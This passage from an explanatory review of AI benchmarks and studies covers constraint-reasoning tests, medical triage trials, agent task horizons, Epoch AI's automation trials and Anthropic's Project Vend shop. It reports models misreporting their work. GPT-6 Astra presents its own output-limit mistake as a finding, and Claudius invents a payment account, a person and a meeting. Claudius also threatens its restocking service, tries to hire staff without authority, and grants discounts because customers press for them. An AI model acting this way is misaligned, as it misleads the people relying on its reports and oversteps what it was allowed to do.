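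| Qwen3.5, 27 billion | +2.2 | 1 km | 3 km |
| gpt-oss-20b | +2.3 | 3 km | never |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.4 | 10 m | 500 m |

The four Qwen3 models are the study's closest thing to a test of size alone, and their preference for walking did not fall steadily with size. The 14-billion-parameter model preferred walking far more strongly than the 8-billion-parameter one. In the gpt-oss pair, the larger model did get the question right. But the study covers only seven models, and its one-word format puts models that normally reason before answering at a disadvantage. Given room to reason, gpt-oss-20b would probably not recommend walking 100 kilometres for coffee.

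gpt-oss-120b succeeded because its preference for walking was weak, with a score of only +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so a small shift was enough to make it choose driving. Its score for the car wash also fell with distance, so the need for the car did not determine its answer either. It still chooses correctly at short distances, walking for coffee and driving to the car wash, but the weakness appears in other questions. Li and colleagues gave 14 models 142 everyday questions with an unstated constraint, this time letting them answer freely. The models averaged 84.2% correct, but only 61.5% when the constraint was that some object had to be at the destination. On those questions gpt-oss-120b scored 31.7%, below the 41.7% of the smaller gpt-oss model.

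### Asking each question twice

A model can therefore recommend driving to the car wash without having taken the car into account. It may have learned only that driving is the safer answer to questions of this kind, which is enough to get full marks on a test where driving is always right. Li and colleagues address this by asking each question twice, changing one fact the second time so that the constraint no longer applies, as when someone is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and can walk.

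Let p_A be the probability that the model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the constraint applies, and p_R the probability that it chooses the same option when the constraint has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

S = p_A − p_R

A model that responds perfectly to the constraint has a selectivity of 1. A model that always answers "drive" has p_A = 1 and p_R = 1, so its selectivity is zero even though it scores perfectly on the usual kind of test.

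For the CORE-100 benchmark, researchers wrote 100 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differ by only a few words. For example, changing "couch" to "lamp" replaces something too heavy to carry with something light. The researchers tested ten models, including several leading commercial ones, and asked each question seven times. The table shows some of the results, with selectivity calculated before rounding.

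| | p_A | p_R | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint that applied, which put it first by the usual measure. But in 18% of its answers it acted on a constraint that was absent, so its selectivity was 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, which ranked fourth. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the demanding option in both versions. All ten models acted on absent constraints more often than they missed real ones.

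Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters, but the comparison favours the raters. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four out of five raters agreed on the best action in each version, and this rule alone guaranteed the raters a selectivity of at least 0.6. Selectivity also counts both kinds of error equally, though they are rarely equally serious in practice. Driving a lamp home wastes a little fuel, but walking to the car wash wastes the trip. Selectivity is better than ordinary accuracy for measuring whether a model noticed what the situation required, but it probably penalises cautious models too heavily to reflect how useful their advice is.

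The more serious error persists. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other type of constraint. GPT-5.4 did so only 47% of the time. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, the models chose "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

Paired questions also make prompts that seem to solve the problem look less effective. Li and colleagues tried three instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for achieving the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly raised selectivity, by just 0.04. Listing conditions had raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points in the earlier, broader test. On the pairs, it barely changed GPT-5.4's answers where the constraint applied and made the model invent constraints more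 often where it did not.

Jo's experiment also lacked a version in which walking was right, so part of the rise to 85% could be a general lean towards driving. The task statements the model wrote are some evidence against this, because its answer depended on whether it had made the car or the person the subject of the task.

### Models that notice the problem and carry on

Unlike the car wash question, which has a correct option, the requests in SaliTrap, a benchmark from July 2026, are impossible to fulfil, and the right response is to point this out. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 such requests and padded them with numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. For example, a user wants to carry water with a slotted spoon, light a cigarette lighter 50 metres under water, or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.

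Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of cases. Eight of the others avoided it in less than 30%. Claude Opus improved from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT improved from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5, but DeepSeek fell from 23.8% with its older R1 to 14.4% with V4 Pro. Models fell into the trap more often when a request contained more numbers.

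These percentages do not measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected the items to make models fail. They tried each request on a strong model. If the model spotted the trap, they rewrote the request to hide it better, and they kept the versions that made the model fail. They also had no human comparison group, so the results don't show how many people would start calculating too.

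Models often pointed out the trap and then produced the plan anyway. GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, did this on 44% of the items and avoided the trap on only 27%. The paper also states that GLM-5.1 complied 86% of the time after recognising a trap, but that figure leaves out every case in which it recognised the trap and refused. The strongest models failed this way less often, with Claude Opus 4.7 doing so on 13.5% of items.

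To find out whether the models had the relevant knowledge, Wu and colleagues went back to the cases in which four models had noticed the trap but complied anyway. When they asked about the impossible step by itself, more than 90% of the answers were right. They conclude that the task suppresses knowledge the model has. For these cases the conclusion is sound but not very surprising, since the model had already mentioned the problem the first time. They did not repeat the test for the cases in which a model did the whole calculation without objecting, which made up 31% of Claude Opus 4.7's answers and about 60% of several weaker models'. In some of those cases, the model may not have known that the step was impossible.

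Short instructions to check whether a task is feasible raised the scores of the models tested with them. But every item in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that became more likely to call any task impossible would also score higher. The benchmark would need matching requests that can be carried out to show whether the instructions made models better at identifying impossible tasks.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) is a smaller benchmark that gives a clearer comparison across generations. It tested eight models on 100 questions of 20 kinds, such as whether to look up troubleshooting steps online when the internet connection is down. GPT-4o scored 39.7% and the later GPT-5.4 scored 70.7%. The best, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, scored 80.3%. Differences in size within a generation mattered much less. GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini had identical scores, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was only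 three points behind the much larger Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning. Something other than size may therefore account for most of the improvement, but companies don't disclose enough about their models to say what.

Questions like the car-wash one were among the hardest, and models averaged 40% on them. Tang did not test people on the questions, and a few of the official answers are debatable. In one question, the choice is between walking and sailing to a repair dock 100 metres away. The expected answer is to sail, but a boat that needs repairs may not be fit to sail.

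### A medical trial with members of the public

In all these tests the researchers wrote the question and the model only had to answer it. People who need advice have to describe their own situation, often without knowing which details matter. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) studied this in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in Britain, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone who falls ill at home and agreed on the best course of action in each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering.

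The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. People in three of the groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) as much as they liked. Those in the fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted health website. Participants read up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group produced 600 responses.

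Given the full text of a scenario, the models on their own named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The four groups did not differ reliably in choosing a course of action, and about 43% of all choices were right.

The transcripts show where the information was lost.

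| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a relevant condition when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that participants left important information out of their opening message in 16 of them. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more later, sometimes because the model asked. More information was lost between the models' answers and the participants' conclusions. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but only about half that share of participants named one at the end. The models suggested 2.21 possible conditions on average, of which about a third were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones.

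The participants were partly to blame, since they were imagining an illness for a small payment and may have been less attentive than someone in pain. But the models also made mistakes that they had not made when given the full written scenario. Two participants described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, yet one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A good doctor knows that patients leave things out and asks about them, so a model that diagnoses correctly from a complete description has only part of the competence the job requires.

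Even without participants, the models were much better at naming conditions than at choosing what to do. Given the whole scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because any one condition from the doctors' list counted as correct, whereas the course of action had to match exactly. Still, the lower score matters because the course of action determines whether the patient goes to hospital.

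Ordinary tests would not have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, while participants using them scored below 20% in the trial on the same conditions. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

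Users with more training may get more out of a model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial with 68 students. Those who could use a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those who could not. Medical students are better placed to judge which details matter and which suggestion fits, but the cases and scoring also differed from those in the British trial.

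### Newer models and the opening message

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models they tested are now several generations old. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models on related tasks, but without human users. These studies can show whether the models' side of the conversation has improved, but not whether people now make better decisions.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a report that ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, had recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of emergencies. The original test made the model answer with one of four letters and forbade it to ask questions. On one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the letter for emergency care in none of 25 attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its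 own words. For GPT-5.2, the count rose from 4 to 25. The answer format can therefore create an apparent gap between what a model says and what it chooses, and it may have done so in Claude Opus 4.7's vote on the car wash.

Free text was not always better, however. When the researchers ran the original study's 60 cases on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the models chose an acceptable level of urgency in 81.8% of answers with the original format and 78.7% in free text. Many free-text answers told patients to go to hospital if they had some further symptom, and a single-message test can't score what happens next. The 81.8% is higher than the 56.3% in Bean's study, but that doesn't show progress, because the cases were different and 24 of the 60 had two adjacent levels that counted as acceptable.

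Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) examined the opening of the conversation in a small demonstration in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". This patient turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin, which can be fatal. They tried each case once on an OpenAI model, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medication in its first reply.

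A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the nine to zero, so the models could hold back their advice when told to. But even then, only one of the three started by asking the vomiting patient the decisive question, about illness or medication.

A larger test, *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), found much the same. It gave 11 models medical conversations that stopped at various points and scored what each model told the patient to do next. Brief instructions improved the scores of ten models. But when the right step was to ask for more information, the models did so in only 33.5% of their answers, and they often recommended care too soon. Another model sorted the answers into four categories, which may have penalised some that both recommended care and asked a question. Still, the failure resembles the one in the button game, where Gemma 2 chose well once it had seen every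 button's reward but rarely looked for information it lacked.

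## Long computer tasks across model generations

Unlike a medical assistant, which leaves the patient to act on its advice, an agent on a long computer task takes every step itself. A program or a person then checks the result, such as a changed setting, a placed order or a finished report. Scores on these tests have risen a great deal over several generations of models. But the tests rarely record what a model could have said about the same task, so they measure only the doing side of the knowing-doing gap.

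### Websites and desktops

WebArena, released in 2023, gives agents 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including an online shop and a discussion forum. OSWorld followed in 2024 with 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. Both check results using rules written in advance. Zhu and Cai recount that, in the original studies, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the WebArena tasks, compared with 78.24% for people, and the best agent on OSWorld completed less than 12.2%, compared with 72.4% for people. GPT-4 could already explain how to return a purchase or sort a spreadsheet, so the shortfall was mostly in carrying out such tasks.

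By January 2025, OpenAI was reporting 58.1% on WebArena and 38.1% on OSWorld for an agent it had trained to use a screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* now reports results on OSWorld 2.0, the successor to OSWorld. Astra scores 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scores 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Astra's score is almost the same as the human score on the original OSWorld, but the tasks are different, so this does not show that Astra has caught up with people.

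Scores on other current tests are also well short of 100%. Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, describes one such test in its *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*. Each task gives the agent a request like those an office worker would get, in its own small simulated company. The test scores only the data the agent leaves behind, not its reply. The best scores are 65% in finance, 46% in customer support and 43% in human resources. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of hard tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* ranks Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, just ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra.

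The rise since 2023 is too large to dismiss, but it is weak evidence about the effect of size alone, since developers changed much else between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Developers also had an advantage on these tests because they could train agents directly on similar tasks. A program that can check whether an agent has completed a task can also supply the reward for reinforcement learning.

### How long a task an agent can finish

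Percentages from different benchmarks are hard to compare, because each depends on how difficult its tasks are. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues introduced its method in 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*:

1. Skilled people carry out each task, mostly in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and METR records how long they take.
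2. An agent attempts the same tasks, several times each.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time.
4. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which is the same as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

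where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon 15 minutes, which makes k about 1. The table shows what the same k would imply for an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours.

| Chance of success | Human time for the task |
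|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 75 minutes |
| 90% | 33 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, since a few faulty tasks would distort a measurement at 99%. Still, a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that someone can hand an agent five hours of work and expect it to be finished. The curve also falls more gently than the step-accuracy formula would predict, since tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and agents can undo some of their errors. At four times the horizon, the curve gives a success rate of 20%, compared with 6% for constant accuracy per step and no recovery.

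Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) estimated roughly two doublings a year and forecast that by the end of 2026 agents would complete tasks about a day long half the time.

METR's researchers caution that the people they timed were new to the software. On a handful of real jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, so an agent with a one-hour horizon may only match what an insider does in a few minutes. Agents also did worse on tasks that METR rated as messier, such as those where the situation could change during the work, although success on these tasks rose at a similar pace. Zhu and Cai point out that even the messier tasks are comparatively clean, and that many uses require far more than 50% reliability.

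Horizons also depend on the kind of work. Epoch AI reports that METR's horizons for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking are 40 to 100 times shorter than METR's headline figures, so a five-hour horizon would become three to seven and a half minutes. Both have grown at about the same rate, however. At two doublings a year, the shorter horizons are about three years behind. On this evidence, visual computer use lags programming but has not stalled, though it could still level off later.

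### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A horizon averages over attempts, so it does not distinguish an agent that completes the same half of the tasks every time from one that completes every task half the time. A company can give the first agent only the tasks it handles well, but can't do this with the second, even though that agent evidently can do all of them.

The benchmark τ-bench, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024, measures this directly. An agent plays a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. It has a written policy, tools for changing the company's database, and a customer played by another language model. At the end, a program compares the database with the state it ought to be in. The researchers then repeat each conversation from the start. If an agent succeeds in c out of n trials of a task, the estimated chance that it would succeed in all of k trials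 is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight trials. Its chance of success on one trial is 75%, but its chance of succeeding four times out of four is 15/70, or 21%. Many benchmarks report the chance of at least one success instead. For this agent, that would be 100% over four trials, because it failed only twice in eight.

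GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on the shop tasks but solved fewer than 25% of them in all eight trials. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. So it was reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. Zhu and Cai observe that a system that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable at completing it every time.

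Inconsistency is a real shortfall in competent action, but it is weak evidence of a structural limit. An agent that gets a refund right six times in eight has the knowledge and the means to do it. More training on action might make it succeed more consistently. A harness that checks the result and tries again could also help, though retrying is not enough when a mistake does lasting harm, such as refunding the wrong customer.

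### Games without instructions

Web pages and office programs are familiar to language models because their training text includes many manuals and help pages. ARC-AGI-3 tests what they do without such help. An agent plays turn-based games that come with no instructions, so it has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The foundation behind the test first had about 500 members of the public play the games. It scores an agent by comparing the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the median for people who completed that level, so an agent that tries everything until something works scores low.

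ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for one model in two harnesses. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The other uses OpenAI's features for managing context, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
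| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people do, though ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than even an AI that could finish every game. The run with OpenAI's features also cost less, about $17,000 compared with about $26,000 for the standard run at maximum effort, probably because a model that keeps its reasoning does not have to work the game out again.

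The result weakens the claim that language models cannot act competently in unfamiliar settings. Dreyfus worried that a network without human needs would see the wrong similarities in new situations, and these games were designed to be new. However, developers could have trained models on the public examples, so the genre may be less new to the models than the individual games. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, so they don't test whether a model can handle a customer who wants something other than what he asked for. ARC Prize says the test doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

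The gap between the harnesses matters as much as the top score. The model was the same in both columns, but with the standard harness it apparently had trouble choosing what to write down for later, which hid most of its ability to play. The standard results at low effort, read alone, could therefore give the false impression that Astra cannot learn an unfamiliar game. A person playing the game would remember, so it is reasonable to count the loss against the model when comparing it with people, but not to treat it as a limit on what a language model can do with a suitable memory.

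People keep more of an advantage over models in longer games. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe tests on Slay the Spire, a card game in which an early choice may matter hours later. In six months, the leading models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. The game is nearly a decade old and models know a lot about it from text, so the researchers tested a sequel released in 2026 to see how much this helped. Astra won 35% of games at the sequel's hardest setting, which is easier than the original's, while top players win about 95%. So the models were not relying only on what others had written about the first game.

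### Work that professionals judge

A program can inspect the state of a game or database, but for much paid work, a person has to decide whether the result is good enough. In February 2026, Epoch AI argued that benchmark designers had been "searching under the streetlight", because tests that run automatically need clean tasks with definite answers. Its example was GDPval, OpenAI's collection of tasks from many occupations, on which GPT-5.2 had reached the level of industry experts without much visible effect on the economy.

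Automatic scoring can't be the whole explanation in that case, since OpenAI had professionals compare the models' work with human work without knowing which was which. GDPval also gave the models clear instructions and the files they needed, whereas in an actual job, working out what the task is and finding the relevant material takes much of the day. Other obstacles, such as cost and slow adoption, may also have limited the economic effect.

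A newer test, AA-Briefcase, includes that search. Its projects would take a person weeks, and the information for them is scattered across thousands of messages, emails, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the best score but met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the requirements.

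GDPx has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise rival benchmarks such as Agents' Last Exam for using fields chosen by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. For GDPx, they chose the fields where they expect advanced models to matter most.

The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that clients had actually paid for. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects worth a combined $144,000, from 358 freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. People compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's is at least as good. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out. Less than eight months later,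 Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of about one project.)

All three of the newer models used stronger scaffolding than earlier entrants, so some of the rise since the index began is due to the scaffolding. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is better evidence that the model itself matters. The low scores are harder to interpret. Many projects call for video, sound or 3D design, and an agent might fail at them because it cannot see or hear its own work properly, even if it knows what the client wants.

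### Epoch AI tries to automate its own jobs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has gone furthest in testing agents on its own staff's work. It began with the February article, in which one of its researchers gave agents three of his tasks: rebuilding an interactive web page for an economic model, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and copying a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. None of the results was good enough to use. He estimated a 10% chance that an agent would succeed at the web page by the end of the year, 5% for the article and 10% for the copying, although he considered the copying dull work that takes him about two hours.

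In October 2026 Epoch AI tried the idea again with six models and 11 tasks. Mantell and Stewart write that the tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received about the same background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Staff graded the output against a rubric listing what they would require of a colleague's work.

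Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average, but that every piece of work fell short of what the group would accept from a person. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports on a new round in November, with newer models at the top. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre.

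A model can average 82% and still finish almost no tasks. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each independently with a probability of 0.82, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 0.65, it would do so about 1% of the time, and at 0.95 about 60%. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally important, and Hong and colleagues suspect that models score mainly on the easier ones. Still, the arithmetic explains how a model can lead AA-Briefcase while completing only 3% of its tasks.

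It also means that agents can become useful suddenly, just as other abilities seem to appear suddenly when a test counts only complete success. Epoch AI dropped one task, making a basic chart, from its study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on the first try, and the group now partly automates that step. The rubric is the more informative measure of whether action is improving, but acceptable work matters more to an employer deciding whether to rely on an agent, because a person has to find and fix the faults in every faulty piece.

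### Why two tied models can differ by 17 points

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch AI's own work. The simplest explanation is that models with equal totals can have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous pair, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. In mathematics Astra scored 170, a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. A lead in mathematics is of little benefit in Epoch AI's work, which is making charts and data tools.

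That cannot be the full story, because the earlier pair had the same uneven strengths and still tied at 65% in October. Mowshowitz (2026), an AI commentator, offers another explanation in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In his view, GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but has great difficulty telling what the user wanted. If he is right, Astra would do better when a program or another model scores the work than when a colleague has to use it. This is one person's assessment, and he did not test it against Epoch AI's tasks, but it would account for the pattern.

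Astra did come first on GDPx, another test of professional work, although Kan and colleagues call it bad at software engineering and describe Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. Hand grading limits a study to a few tasks, and there was only one attempt at each in October, so a couple of unlucky results could move an average by several points. The 17 points are good evidence that the index does not determine how well a model does office work, but weaker evidence about which model is better at it in general.

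### Slips of execution and errors of judgement

An agent can fail because it carries out a sensible plan badly, or because it plans poorly or misjudges the result. The copying task in February produced mostly failures of execution. Claude, working through a browser, wrongly reported that no menu had opened and ended up reading the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text, but left out some footnotes, made up others and put the cursor in the wrong place. The rebuilt web page had similar problems. It worked, but its predictions were far from the original's and it lacked a feature for comparing results.

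The article had deeper problems. Claude Opus 4.5 gave reasons why forecasters had underestimated progress but no evidence for them. After about forty comments over two rounds, it had fixed some faults and introduced new ones, and the researcher decided he would rather start again. By October, execution had improved, but such problems were still common. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples to work from, it included so much that the main point was hard to find, whereas a staff designer had made a clean, simple chart.

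One experiment contained both kinds of fault. While testing other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. People make that mistake too. But Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, whereas a careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first. Astra could have explained that a low limit cuts answers off, so it probably had the knowledge and did not use it.

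The research tasks in November showed the same weakness in other forms. Hong found that models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

As models improve, their simple mistakes seem to disappear before their errors of judgement do. The Decoder reports that the types of error on AA-Briefcase change with model strength, and that weaker models fail at basic execution. In the October study, open models struggled even with well-defined tasks, while the leading closed models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short on designing experiments and interpreting results. This order has exceptions, such as Astra's output limit, and some tasks that people find trivial stayed difficult for models for a long time.

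Training alone could explain this order, without any structural limit. A program can check whether code runs and reward the model for it, but it cannot easily check whether an experiment was worth doing. Epoch AI makes the same point about writing, where developers have trouble measuring progress because it is hard to say what counts as good. People can judge such work, as Epoch AI's staff did, but slowly and at some expense. Using a model as the judge would be cheaper, but a model that rates its own output above better human work would reward the faults that remain.

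## Shops run by models, in simulation and in real trade

Running a shop takes a good deal of judgement, but the result is easy to score from the bank balance. Since 2025, researchers have put language models in charge of small simulated and real businesses, and have repeated the tests with newer models. The simulated and real jobs are similar enough to show whether progress in simulation carries over to real trade.

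### A shop in Anthropic's office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler, though the model was not told this. The agent, which the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and used Slack to communicate with its customers, who were Anthropic employees. It could search the web, and it kept notes because the shop's full history would not fit in the model's input.

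Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When an employee asked for a brand of Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch goods. It also took up an employee's suggestion to sell specialised items by pre-order. But it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and sold them at a loss. It gave discount codes to people who pressed for them and gave some goods away. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

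Claudius could state the right policy on discounts but did not keep to it. An employee questioned the sense of giving Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of the customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again to customers who asked for money off.

Poor memory may explain part of this, since Anthropic lists it among the main difficulties of the first phase. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the model knew enough about retail, but its training had rewarded agreeable answers in conversation, and a shop that agrees to every customer's request loses money.

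On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service. It also said that it had signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. It returned to normal after it noticed that the date was 1 April. Its notes then recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security told it that someone had modified it as an April Fool's joke.

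Anthropic does not know what caused this. The false statements probably stayed in the record, where the model could build on them. That would fit Sinha and colleagues' finding that mistakes in a model's context lead to more mistakes, but one episode can't confirm the explanation.

### New models, new tools and a manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, neither of which it had trained to run a shop. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and Claudius opened new machines in New York and London. But Anthropic had also rewritten the instructions and added tools, so the improved financial results do not by themselves show that the newer models were better at running a shop.

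Some of the improvement clearly came from changes to the harness. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, which made selling at a loss less likely. Payment links let it collect money before it placed an order. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before answering a customer's request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

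These changes might have helped the old model just as much. Testing this would require running Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools or Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones, and Anthropic reports results for neither. The customers also behaved differently, since employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. The number of discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash approved about eight times as many requests for leniency towards customers as it refused. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole price of an item instead of part of it. The two agents sometimes chatted all night, drifting from sales figures to "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have started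 to make money in spite of its manager. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it had the same blind spots and mostly repeated Claudius's judgement. Claudius did get information it had lacked from a record of what each item cost.

The mistakes that remained in phase two are more informative about the newer models. An engineer proposed a contract fixing the January price of a large quantity of onions, and both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that person as a security officer, though it had no authority to hire anyone and the $10 an hour it offered was below California's minimum wage. During a vote on what to name the manager, an employee persuaded Claudius that another employee had been elected manager.

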